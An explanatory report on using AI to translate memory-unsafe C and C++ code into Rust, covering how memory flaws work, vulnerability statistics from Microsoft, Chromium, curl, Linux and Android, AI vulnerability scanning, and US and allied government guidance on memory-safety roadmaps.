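# AI-assisted migration of critical code to memory-safe languages

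## What is memory safety, and why rewrite working code to get it?

AI-assisted migration to memory-safe languages is the use of AI models to translate existing software, most of it in C and C++, into languages that rule out common and dangerous memory errors. The new language is usually Rust, which runs about as fast as C. Operating systems, browsers and network equipment still depend heavily on C and C++. Both languages let a program read and write memory by address and leave the programmer responsible for making every access correct.

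Memory safety means that a program can read and write memory only while it is entitled to use that memory. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Go, Java or Swift, enforces this by default through its compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) or its runtime (the supporting code that runs alongside the program). A memory flaw is a vulnerability caused by a violation of memory safety. A logic flaw is a mistake in what a program is written to do, such as a web service letting anyone delete its database without logging in, and it can occur in any language.

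### How memory safety fails

Dan Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a tiny login program to explain the problem in his February 2026 keynote at the NDSS security conference, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. The program, written in C, sets aside eight bytes of memory (a buffer) for a password and creates a number called `success`, which starts at zero. It copies whatever the user typed into the buffer and sets `success` to one if the contents match the stored password. It then prints a welcome if `success` is anything but zero.

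The copying function isn't given the buffer's size, so it copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a piece of text in C. Suppose the compiler has put `success` directly after the buffer, and the user types the letter a nine times. The first eight letters fill the buffer and the ninth lands in `success`, making it nonzero. The comparison with the real password fails, but the program never resets `success` to zero, so the user gets in. Writing past the end of a buffer like this is called a buffer overflow. Even the correct password causes one, because its eight characters and end marker need nine bytes. In this layout, the extra byte is a zero written over a zero, so nobody would notice.

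An attacker can do worse than get past a login. The same region of memory usually holds the address where the processor will resume when the current function ends, and an attacker who overwrites that address can choose what the machine runs next. A hacker writing as Aleph One described this kind of attack in 1996, and Wallach notes in the keynote's abstract that attackers have used it ever since. Reading past the end of a buffer can also do damage. In the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, the encryption library OpenSSL did not check a length supplied by the other side of the connection, so it sent back memory that should have stayed private.

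Such mistakes survive testing because the C standard does not define what happens when a program writes past the end of a buffer. Programmers call this undefined behaviour, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains it. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter in Brown University's edition of the standard Rust textbook, lists some possible results: the program may crash immediately, run with no visible problem, or run until an attacker finds an input that exploits the mistake.

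In C, a program asks for a block of memory and gives it back ("frees" it) when finished. Using the old address after that is a bug called a use after free. *CWE-416*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that frees a block when an error occurs and some lines later passes the same address to the function that writes the error log. By then another part of the program may have received that block for its own data. An attacker who can influence what either part writes there may be able to leak data, crash the program or, if the block holds the addresses of functions to call, run their own code.

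Type confusion means that a program stores one kind of data in memory and later treats it as another. MITRE's *CWE-843* gives the example of a message that uses the same bytes to hold either the address of a name or an ID number. The program stores the address of the text "Hello World", overwrites it with a number that is one higher, and then uses that number as the address, so it prints "ello World". An attacker who chose the number could choose where the program reads from. *CWE-843* also describes a logic error in Perl, a memory-safe language, where a comparison with the wrong kind of value makes every user an administrator without corrupting memory.

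Wallach cites an estimate that memory flaws cause about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, by 21 researchers from universities and industry, stresses that a single error, perhaps one line among several million, can give an attacker total control of a system.

### How Rust prevents it

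Rust checks bounds to prevent buffer overflows. The length of an array is part of its type, so the compiler rejects a program that tries to access element 6 of a five-element array, as Google's Rust teaching material shows. Often the compiler cannot determine the position in advance because it depends on what a user types. The check then happens while the program runs, and an out-of-bounds access stops the program before it can read or overwrite adjacent memory. The compiler omits the check where it can prove that an access is in bounds, which limits the slowdown.

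Wallach asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to translate the login program into safe, simple Rust. The result stores the user's input in a string as long as it needs to be and compares it directly with the password. The eight-byte buffer and the flag are gone. The Rust version also exits quietly if the user types nothing, a case the C version does not handle. Wallach wants such a translator to preserve the program's behaviour on good inputs but change it on bad ones.

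Bounds checks don't prevent a use after free, in which a program uses an address that was valid until the memory there was freed. Java and Go prevent this with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and reclaims memory only when nothing refers to it any more. Rust uses ownership and borrowing rules instead of a garbage collector. The compiler enforces these rules, which determine which part of a program may use or free a piece of memory, and when.

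Under Rust's ownership rules, every block on the heap (the region for data that may outlive the function that created it) belongs to exactly one variable. Rust frees the block when that variable goes out of scope, and ordinary Rust code cannot free it by hand and then keep using it. Assigning the data to another variable or passing it to a function moves ownership and makes the old variable unusable.

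In an example from Brown University's chapter, a variable `first` holds the text "Ferris", and the program passes it to a function that adds " Jr." to the end. The longer text needs a bigger block of memory, so the program allocates one, copies the text across and frees the old block. `first` still contains the old address, so a later line that printed it would read freed memory. The Rust compiler rejects that line with an error for using a value after moving it. The program also cannot free the block twice, because only one variable owns it at a time.

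Moving ownership at every step would make programs clumsy, so Rust also lets code borrow data through a reference, which gives access without ownership. Brown University's *References and Borrowing* states the rule that a program must never share a piece of data and change it at the same time. For example, suppose a program has a list of three numbers with room for only three. It makes a reference to the third number, adds a fourth to the list, and then prints the third through the reference. Adding the fourth number moves the whole list to a new, larger block of memory, but the reference still points to the old block.

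The compiler catches this by tracking whether each variable may read, write, or own its data. Making the reference removes the list's write permission until the reference is last used, so the line that adds a fourth number does not compile. If the programmer prints before adding the number, the program compiles and is correct.

To guard against type confusion, Rust offers values that carry a tag recording which kind of value they hold, and code has to check the tag before it can reach the contents. Rust also has C's arrangement, in which two kinds of value share the same bytes with no tag, but a program can read them only in code marked `unsafe`.

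### Where the guarantee has gaps

Unsafe Rust consists of such marked sections, in which the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for ensuring memory safety. It exists partly because the compiler must reject any program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter in the Rust Project's standard textbook, gives the example of a function that splits a list in two and returns both halves for editing. This is safe because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler rejects it because it cannot tell that the two writable references point to different parts of the list. Unsafe Rust also exists because operating systems and hardware drivers have to work with raw memory addresses, and no compiler can know enough about those addresses to prove that using them is safe.

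Rust's `unsafe` marker permits five extra operations, including following a raw pointer (an address without Rust's usual guarantees), changing a global variable, and calling a function marked unsafe. Rust's checks still apply inside the marked section, including the borrowing rules for ordinary references.

If the programmer gets one of those operations wrong, the program has undefined behaviour, just as in C, and the damage may show up far from the marked section. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* requires unsafe code to be written so that no safe code using it can trigger undefined behaviour. The list-cutting function meets this requirement because it first checks that the cut falls inside the list. Without that check, a caller who passed a wrong number could corrupt memory without writing `unsafe`. Still, the marker shows reviewers where to look, and C has no equivalent.

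The foreign function interface (FFI) is the boundary across which code in one language calls code in another, here mostly C and Rust. To call a C function, a Rust programmer declares its name and the types of its inputs. According to the Rust Project's guide *Foreign Function Interface*, the compiler cannot check whether this declaration is correct. It also cannot check what the C code does with a memory address it receives. Rust therefore treats foreign functions as unsafe unless the programmer declares them safe.

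Careful programmers put a safe wrapper around such calls. The guide's wrapper for snappy accepts a Rust list, which carries its own length, and passes the list's address and length to the library, so callers cannot supply a mismatched length. This prevents Rust code from misusing the library, but it does not prevent an overflow inside the library, and undefined behaviour there can affect the Rust code too. ANSSI's *Foreign Function Interface (FFI)*, part of the French cybersecurity agency's guidance on Rust, describes the boundary as "by its very nature unsafe".

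Teams that migrate a large program piece by piece will have Rust on one side of that boundary and old C on the other for years. Even programs in other memory-safe languages rarely avoid C entirely. The twenty-one researchers point out that the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python are often written in C and C++ or depend heavily on them.

### Patching one flaw or removing the class

The code mostly works, and its owners already patch it. But for a patch to help, someone who will report the flaw has to find it. Then a maintainer has to understand it and write a fix, and users have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw it reveals. Each new flaw requires the same steps.

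The industry has tried to get ahead of that cycle. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes successive generations of defenses, from patching to mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit, and then to tools that search for flaws. One such tool is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. Wallach lists a dozen such measures, from developer training to sandboxing, under the heading "We've tried everything!" All have helped somewhat, but according to the twenty-one researchers, the rate of memory flaws has stayed roughly constant for more than two decades. They explain that many mitigations block only some attack techniques, and others depend on secrets that an attacker can guess or leak.

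Removing the whole class of flaws, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to find each one. A developer who translates the login program into safe Rust removes the overflow even without knowing it was there. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, to translate critical open-source libraries with AI, relies on this advantage. So does DARPA's *TRACTOR*, a programme to automate the translation of C into Rust. Users still have to install the new version, and IFP concedes that critical infrastructure often runs on outdated software. But one installation removes every flaw of this kind from the translated code, except any that remain in unsafe sections or behind the FFI.

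Google thinks old code is mostly the wrong place to start, because flaws have something like a half-life. If their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of λ years, the share of the original flaws still present after t years is e^(−t/λ). With an average of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source projects, the factor is 3.4. On this model, most of the danger is in recent code, and rewriting older code removes fewer flaws per line. Google advises teams to write new code in Rust, make it work smoothly with existing code, and leave most of that code alone.

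That is a serious argument against rewriting everything, but it depends on people looking for flaws in old code and fixing them. The measured lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, so they are little help in judging flaws that everyone has missed. A library with a handful of volunteer maintainers, the sort IFP wants to translate first, also gets far less scrutiny than Android.

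AI changes who can search code for vulnerabilities. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests to find them or close the customer's account. It can't stop a thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and runs the model on other machines. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek say that such a thief can use the model "in any way you wish". The thief could search widely used C code for as long as the computing power lasts, and would have no reason to report the flaws. A commentary carried by LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, predicted that AI agents would soon produce complete chains of exploits, while the move to memory-safe software was going slowly. IFP worries about adversaries using any AI, stolen or not. If defenders cannot count on finding each flaw first, some would rather spend the money on reducing the number of flaws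 in the code.

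## How many serious flaws come from memory-unsafe code, and where are they?

### Where the 70% comes from

The estimate that memory flaws make up about 70% of vulnerabilities comes from Microsoft and Google, which each counted the flaws in their own products. Microsoft's security response centre has assessed every vulnerability reported in the company's software since 2004. Each year, memory flaws account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft gives a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue. Matt Miller presented this finding at a conference in February 2019, and Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated it that July. The share had stayed at about 70% for 12 years, according to a ZDNet report quoted in Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety*. A follow-up post by Microsoft (2019) noted that it did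 so despite intense code review, training and static analysis (software that checks source code for mistakes without running it).

Google's figure dates from May 2020 and concerns Chrome. Engineers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, reviewed 912 security bugs from 2015 onwards that were rated high or critical and affected the version ordinary users run. Chromium's *Memory safety* attributes around 70% of these, or about 640, to memory errors, and half of those to use after free.

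The 70% figure is a share of known vulnerabilities in a few very large products that contain a great deal of C and C++. It isn't a share of attacks, some of which need no software vulnerability, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Microsoft counted every flaw with a CVE, while Chromium counted only serious ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still quotes both numbers together in its advice to software makers, and Google (2024) calls 70% the "industry norm".

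Memory flaws may well make up a larger share of the flaws exploited in attacks than of the flaws catalogued. Google reports that they tend to be more severe, easier to reach over a network, useful for more purposes and more likely to attract malicious use. But the catalogue probably overrepresents them, because they are easier to find. A fuzzer detects crashes, but a program that lets the wrong person log in keeps running normally. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, an Anthropic report on one of its AI models, that logic flaws have always been much harder to search for automatically for this reason. The 70% figure may therefore partly reflect better tools for finding memory flaws.

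### Why curl and Linux give different answers

curl is a widely used program and library, written in C, that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, has long fielded requests to rewrite it in Rust, and in autumn 2026 two groups of outsiders did so with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, responded with a count. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed so far that year, a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14, or 17.3%. A Rust curl, he concluded, would still have had the other 67.

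That conclusion holds for a faithful translation, which copies the logic along with its mistakes. But Stenberg doesn't say how severe the 14 were compared with the 67. If the 14 include most of the flaws that let an attacker run code, removing that 17% of the entries would remove much more than 17% of the danger.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), gives a far higher number. He has seen all of the kernel's CVEs for 25 years and thinks "80% would be gone" with Rust, according to ZDNet's account in Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026). In a keynote in Mumbai in June 2026, he said that the kernel was getting about 13 CVEs a day, or nearly 5,000 a year, and that most were simple mistakes in C.

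His 80% figure is an expert's impression, and it covers more than memory flaws. His examples include unchecked pointers and places where a programmer forgot to release a lock, which leaves other parts of the kernel waiting for it indefinitely. Rust also helps with forgotten locks, because it normally releases a lock when the variable that holds it goes out of scope.

A month earlier, at the RustWeek conference in Utrecht, Kroah-Hartman had tied the 80% to a Rust feature still in development, according to It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026). The proposed type, `Untrusted<T>`, would mark data from user programs or hardware, and the compiler would reject kernel code that used the data without validating it. Without that type, Rust deals with around 60% of kernel bugs, according to daily.dev's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!*, a summary of the same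 talk. The kernel had not yet adopted the type, which also needs changes to the Rust compiler.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, also spoke at the Mumbai event and was less enthusiastic about Rust. In remarks reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools*, he said that Rust "fixes a few easy bugs" but not logic errors, which included some of the kernel's most prominent recent bugs. He added that Rust's guarantees stop wherever Rust code interacts with C. Most Rust code in Linux interacts with the kernel's core, which is written in C, though he considers that core much better code because people have tested it in every kind of environment. He is more excited about tools that check C, including automated review of proposed changes.

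The two men disagree more about which bugs deserve attention than about the facts. Kroah-Hartman is talking about every CVE, most of which are minor, while Torvalds is thinking of the few that made news. Rust could remove four fifths of the CVEs and still leave many of the serious ones. Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* reports that Kroah-Hartman himself calls Rust "not a silver bullet" and isn't proposing to rewrite the whole kernel. He wants new drivers and subsystems written in Rust so that the compiler catches small mistakes before a human reviewer has to.

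The Linux kernel team also assigns CVEs very freely. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that any weakness affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability qualifies, so a fix for an obscure crash can receive one. The team published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026. On one day in December 2025, according to LWN, it issued 159 for C code, along with the first ever for the kernel's Rust code. Chromium's engineers counted only high and critical bugs, so they would have left out most obscure crashes. A percentage of Linux CVEs is therefore hard to compare with a percentage of serious Chrome bugs.

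The share of serious flaws that come from memory errors also depends on the kind of program. A browser runs code written by strangers and constantly creates and discards objects that refer to one another, so there are many opportunities for use-after-free bugs. Much of curl's work is following network protocols and deciding which passwords to send to which servers, and a programmer can get these wrong without making a memory error.

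The share of memory flaws may also depend on how closely people have already examined the code. Perfetto's trace processor is a C++ library that reads recordings of what a computer was doing, and security researchers had mostly ignored it. From April 2026, a team at Google scanned it with AI and filed 21 reports. Its maintainer judged 17 of them real in *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*. Ten were missing bounds checks and five were uses after free, so memory flaws made up 88%, compared with 17% for curl in the same year. curl has thousands of tests and gets constant attention. Tools and reviewers probably remove the easy memory flaws from such a project first, which leaves a larger share of logic flaws. Two projects can't prove this, but they suggest that the benefit of translation varies a great deal and is greatest for neglected C and C++ code.

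### What happened in Android

The share of Android's vulnerabilities that are memory flaws has fallen since its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. These languages include Java, Kotlin and Rust, which is the direct replacement for C and C++. In 2019, memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), published by Google, reports that the share was down to 24% by 2024 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

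The share of memory flaws can fall merely because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, a drop of 84%. If those counts and the percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114, while the total roughly halved, from about 290 to 150.

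Google's developers achieved this without rewriting most of Android, and in 2024 most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. They mainly changed the language they used for new code. In the first three quarters of 2025, they added slightly more lines of Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines. Google says its parallel efforts to make the remaining unsafe code safer may also have helped.

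Android now contains about five million lines of Rust. Its developers have found one potential memory flaw in that code, a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and they fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns blocks of memory to programs, would have made the flaw unexploitable anyway. The allocator places inaccessible memory around large blocks, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data.

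One flaw in five million lines is 0.2 per million. Vander Stoep puts the density in Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. That is 5,000 times higher, though he claims only "more than 1000x".

This rate is based on a single flaw, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. If flaws turn up at random, following a Poisson distribution, finding one is compatible at the 95% confidence level with a true average of up to about 5.6. Over five million lines, that would be 1.1 per million, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

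The age of the code is a more serious difficulty. The C and C++ figure comes from "historical data", and people have had many years to find flaws in that code, while much of the Rust is recent. A rough correction is possible using Google's model of how long flaws survive, with an average of 2.5 years. It implies that people would so far have found about a third of the flaws in year-old code and 55% of those in two-year-old code. The true density in Rust might then be two or three times 0.2, which would reduce a thousandfold difference to one of several hundredfold.

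It's harder to correct for differences in the code. Vander Stoep doesn't say which years or components the C and C++ figure covers. In the Hacker News thread on *Rust in Android*, one programmer objected that people tend to rewrite code they understand well and leave the "gnarly horrid mess" alone. Another suggested that changes to older code are riskier.

These objections apply most strongly to Google's findings about productivity. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers have to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer, but it didn't assign tasks to languages at random. On security, as a reply in the thread points out, if only the easy code had moved to Rust, the difficult code still in C++ should have kept producing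 memory flaws. Instead, the share of memory flaws fell roughly in step with the share of new code in unsafe languages.

About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe sections. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as Android's C and C++, they should have produced about 200, but the developers have found one. This is strong evidence that new Rust in Android has far fewer memory flaws than the C and C++ did.

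AI-translated Rust may not do as well. Android's programmers mostly designed their Rust code to follow Rust's rules from the start, and reviewers gave the unsafe sections extra scrutiny. A translator starting from C has to work out which part of the program owns each block of memory, which isn't recorded in the C code, and may fall back on unsafe sections where it can't.

### Is old code safe enough to leave alone?

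Google advises leaving most old code alone because, it argues, vulnerabilities have a half-life and become rarer as code ages. "The problem is overwhelmingly with new code," it wrote in a 2024 post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Google found in 2021 that Android's memory bugs were concentrated in recent changes, and a 2022 study of open-source projects found the same pattern more widely.

The argument depends on a balance between flaws coming in and flaws going out. Let N be the number of memory flaws in a program and r the number that new code adds each year, with λ again the average lifetime. If people find and fix flaws in proportion to how many remain, then

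dN/dt = r − N/λ

If r is constant, the number of flaws settles at rλ. For example, if programmers add 100 flaws a year and the average lifetime is 2.5 years, the program will end up with about 250 flaws. If the programmers then write all new code in a safe language and add no more flaws, about 34 of the 250 will remain after five years, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

Google's simulation is more realistic. In it, the code base doubles every six years, and new work moves to memory-safe languages over ten years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Memory flaws fall sharply by the end, even though the program contains more unsafe code than at the start. Memory flaws in Android fell somewhat faster than the simulation predicted.

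The weak point is the assumption that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found in any given year. In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, to search for vulnerabilities in old and heavily reviewed programs. They gave it each program and its source code in a container without internet access, where it could read the code, run the program and experiment. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs.

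In FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, the model found a 17-year-old flaw much like the one in Wallach's login program. The code that shares files over a network copies data from an incoming message into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. The only length check allows up to 400 bytes, so an attacker without an account could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The model also wrote a working attack that took complete control of the machine.

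FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture, where 65,535 means that no slice owns the part yet. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them is numbered 65,535. The program then mistakes an empty entry for a neighbouring part of the picture and writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability that every fuzzer and reviewer since then had missed. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with it.

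The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Two small mistakes in how it handled network traffic combined to let a remote attacker crash the machine.

A few very old flaws don't refute Google's model, because under exponential decay some flaws last far longer than average. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 900 lasts 17 years and one in 49,000 lasts 27. The 2022 study implies an average of about four years, which raises those shares to roughly one in 64 and one in 740. Large projects have had thousands of flaws, so someone was bound to find a few very old ones. The model predicts how the number of flaws per line differs between old and new code, which Carlini and colleagues don't measure. They also chose to look for memory flaws, partly because such flaws are easy to confirm, so their examples can't show how common these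 flaws are.

The scale of what they found is harder to reconcile with the model of flaw lifetimes. They report thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the AI model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Many of the flaws the AI model found were ten or twenty years old. Yet under the lifetime model, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, fewer than 2% of flaws should outlast ten years and only about one in 3,000 should outlast twenty.

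The most likely explanation is that some flaws are harder to find than others. People find the easy ones within a few years, and those produce the neat curve, while the hard ones barely appear in the data. A flaw's half-life therefore depends on who is searching and what tools they use, and a much better tool can find flaws in code that had seemed nearly free of them.

Evidence from later in 2026 fits this explanation. Google's fuzzers had almost stopped finding bugs in Perfetto's trace processor when the AI scanner found 17 in code written over nine years. Each Linux release from 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 flaws with CVEs. Since version 7.0 the number has exceeded 1,000, and *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) links the rise to AI analysis of the code. These counts cover flaws that developers fixed, and many of the flaws are old. Kroah-Hartman has described a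 Bluetooth bug that went unnoticed for 15 years.

This doesn't weaken the case for writing new code in Rust. AI search could even make old code as safe as Google believes it to be, if maintainers fix the bugs it finds. In March 2026 a kernel developer quoted in LWN's *Significant raise of reports* (2026) suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, so the project might be clearing a long backlog. Reports to Perfetto had already slowed to one or two a week, and its maintainer expects them to dwindle to nothing as the scanner runs out of files.

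But Perfetto had a paid maintainer and somebody else to run the scans, and many open-source projects have neither. When Anthropic published its results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities its model had found, partly because Anthropic was having people check reports before sending them on. An old program's age is weak evidence that it is safe until someone scans it with tools as good as an attacker's and fixes the flaws they find.

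### Why parsers might come first

When rewriting old code, Wallach would start with parsers. A parser reads a stream of bytes, such as a web page, a PDF or a network message, and turns it into data the rest of the program can use. The bytes often come from strangers, so Wallach calls parsers the outer edge of every program's attack surface (the parts an attacker can reach). Programmers who write parsers tend to take shortcuts and assume that the input is well formed, as OpenSSL's developers did in the case of Heartbleed.

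Parsers for simple formats also have memory-safety flaws. Wallach's slides list about twenty known vulnerabilities in parsers for JSON, a plain text format that programs use to exchange data. They include writes and reads past the end of a buffer, a use after free, and numbers too large for their allotted space. Wallach had Gemini collect the vulnerabilities and reminded his audience that Gemini makes mistakes.

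Wallach says that hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++. He gives no source for that number, and it seems to conflict with Chromium's finding that serious memory bugs are "spread evenly across our codebase". Half of Chrome's memory flaws are use-after-free bugs, which usually come from mistakes about an object's lifetime and can happen anywhere in a browser. Rewriting only Chrome's parsers would probably leave most of these bugs in place.

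The case for starting with parsers is stronger if the aim is to stop attackers getting in, because exploiting a flaw in a parser may take only a malicious file, while an outsider may have no way to reach a flaw deep inside a program. In Anthropic's experiment, the model ranked highest the files that parse raw data from the internet or check who a user is, and an attacker with a similar model would probably search in the same order. FFmpeg's flaw was in a video decoder, FreeBSD's was in code that reads network messages, and Perfetto's trace processor is built to read files. These cases give some support for starting with parsers, but Anthropic's search found flaws in such code partly because it started there.

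Google has acted on similar reasoning, despite its general advice to leave old code alone. Chromium's "Rule of 2" forbids developers from combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privileges in the same code. The project used to satisfy the rule mostly by running risky code in separate processes with few privileges, but every process uses memory, and on phones the extra memory use has become hard to accommodate. A parser written in a safe language satisfies the rule without an extra process. Chromium has since replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions.

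A Rust parser can still misread its input, and Wallach warns that this matters because programs make security decisions based on parsers' output. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types text into a website form, and the database runs part of it as a command. This can expose customers' records even when the software has no memory errors.

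## What have governments asked software makers to do?

Since late 2023, the US government and several allies have asked software makers to use memory-safe languages for new products and to publish plans for reducing memory flaws in existing ones. Compliance is voluntary, and the agencies do not demand that companies rewrite all their old code. The best-known deadline in the guidance, 1 January 2026, was for publishing a plan, which a company could do without having translated any C code.

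### What goes into a roadmap

In December 2023, eight agencies from five countries used CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) to ask software makers for memory safety plans. The American signatories were CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The others were the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and two New Zealand bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and CERT NZ.

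Like the twenty-one researchers, the agencies argued that decades of training, testing and mitigations had not solved the problem. That month, an advisory council to CISA (2023) reported that the number of known memory-safety exploits was still growing steadily and that 2023 was on course to set a record.

A memory-safety roadmap is a vendor's published plan for removing memory flaws from its products. The agencies want it to have phases with dates and measurable results. A company might first compare languages, then have developers write one component in its preferred language, then look for its most dangerous memory-unsafe code, and finally rewrite that code.

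The roadmap should also give a date after which the company will write new code only in a memory-safe language. That would nearly stop new memory flaws from entering its products. A company can set such a date without deciding what to do about its old code.

Most products also contain open-source libraries, many of them in C or C++, so the roadmap has to explain how the company will deal with code it didn't write. It should include a plan for training developers. The company should also publish regular updates, perhaps every three or six months, that describe difficulties as well as successes. The agencies want the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap because they consider memory safety a matter of business strategy.

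The agencies also want companies to promise to include a CWE number in every CVE record. This number identifies the type of mistake behind the flaw, such as CWE-416 for a use after free. Some large vendors leave it out. Including it would let outsiders check whether a vendor's memory flaws are becoming rarer.

CISA and its partners advise a team that is new to a language to start with small, new projects, where mistakes do less harm. Once the team has the skills, they advise it to move on to the code that matters most for security, including code that handles users' content, opens network connections, checks who a user is or works with secret keys. Wallach's argument for starting with parsers leads to much the same list.

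The agencies suggest replacing an existing component by running the old and new versions side by side and retiring the old one once their outputs consistently match. If a team can't rewrite a program, it can put a memory-safe program in front of the old one to check that no input exceeds the old program's memory bounds. This check would stop many buffer overflows, but not a use-after-free bug that an input of ordinary size can trigger.

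### From a plan to a deadline

The White House discussed investing in memory safety in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Its Office of the National Cyber Director built on that strategy with a technical report, *Back to the Building Blocks*, on 26 February 2024. A fact sheet released the same day, *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), stresses the need to address undiscovered vulnerabilities, which patching can't do.

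SoS-VO's *Back to the Building Blocks*, a summary on a website for security researchers, lists three ways the office proposed to eliminate memory flaws: memory-safe languages, chips that enforce memory safety, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended. The White House (2024) also published statements of support from companies, academics and civil society groups, including one from the head of Viasat, a satellite company.

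In June 2024, CISA, the FBI and the Australian and Canadian cybersecurity centres published *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects*. They used a tool to count the lines of code in each language across 172 projects from a list of critical open-source software. Of these projects, 52% contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and that code made up 55% of all lines, or about 174 million out of 315 million.

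The 55% figure counts the Linux kernel four times. Besides the main version, the list includes `kvm`, `linux-yocto` and `linux-yocto-contrib`, which are variants with mostly the same code. If only the main version is counted, the unsafe share falls to about 43%. The tool also counted test code that never reaches users.

The unsafe code is also concentrated in a few projects. Half of the projects have 25 lines of it or fewer. With Linux counted once, about two thirds of the unsafe lines are in five projects: the Linux kernel, Chromium, the code behind Firefox, and the compilers LLVM and GCC. A few large migrations could therefore remove most of the unsafe lines, but these five projects are among the biggest and most complicated programs in existence.

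Projects written in memory-safe languages can also depend on unsafe code. Home Assistant, a home automation program written in Python, contained no unsafe code of its own, but it relied on 44 other packages that brought in about 44,000 lines of it. The agencies traced the dependencies of only three projects because doing so takes so much work, and all three depended on unsafe code.

In October 2024, CISA and the FBI published a list of practices they considered exceptionally risky, mainly for companies whose software supports critical infrastructure. CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) listed memory-unsafe languages first. It described starting a new product line in C or C++ as "dangerous" if a suitable memory-safe language was readily available. For an existing product, the bad practice was failing to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026.

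The two agencies revised the list in January 2025 after receiving 78 public comments. CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) asks for a roadmap "by the end of 2025", effectively the same date. The roadmap only has to cover priority components, such as code that faces the network or performs encryption. Products are exempt if the company has announced that support will end before 2030. Customers may keep using these products for years after that, so the exemption could leave some of the oldest code in use without a roadmap or patches.

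The revision also changed the role of hardware protections, which the first version accepted as an alternative to a memory-safe language. The second version recommends memory-safe languages for new product lines and describes hardware and compiler protections as a short-term way to reduce the danger while a company gradually rewrites its high-risk components.

Both versions state that they impose no requirement, and CISA (2025) called the revised list "voluntary guidance" when announcing it. Some coverage made the guidance sound more drastic. Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, explained that the rules were not mandatory, but the headline implied that software makers should abandon both languages by the deadline, when the guidance only asked for a plan by then.

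In February 2025, CISA and the FBI followed up with an alert about buffer overflows. They complained that many manufacturers still used unsafe practices even though effective defences were well documented (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *CISA, FBI publish secure by design alert on memory safety*).

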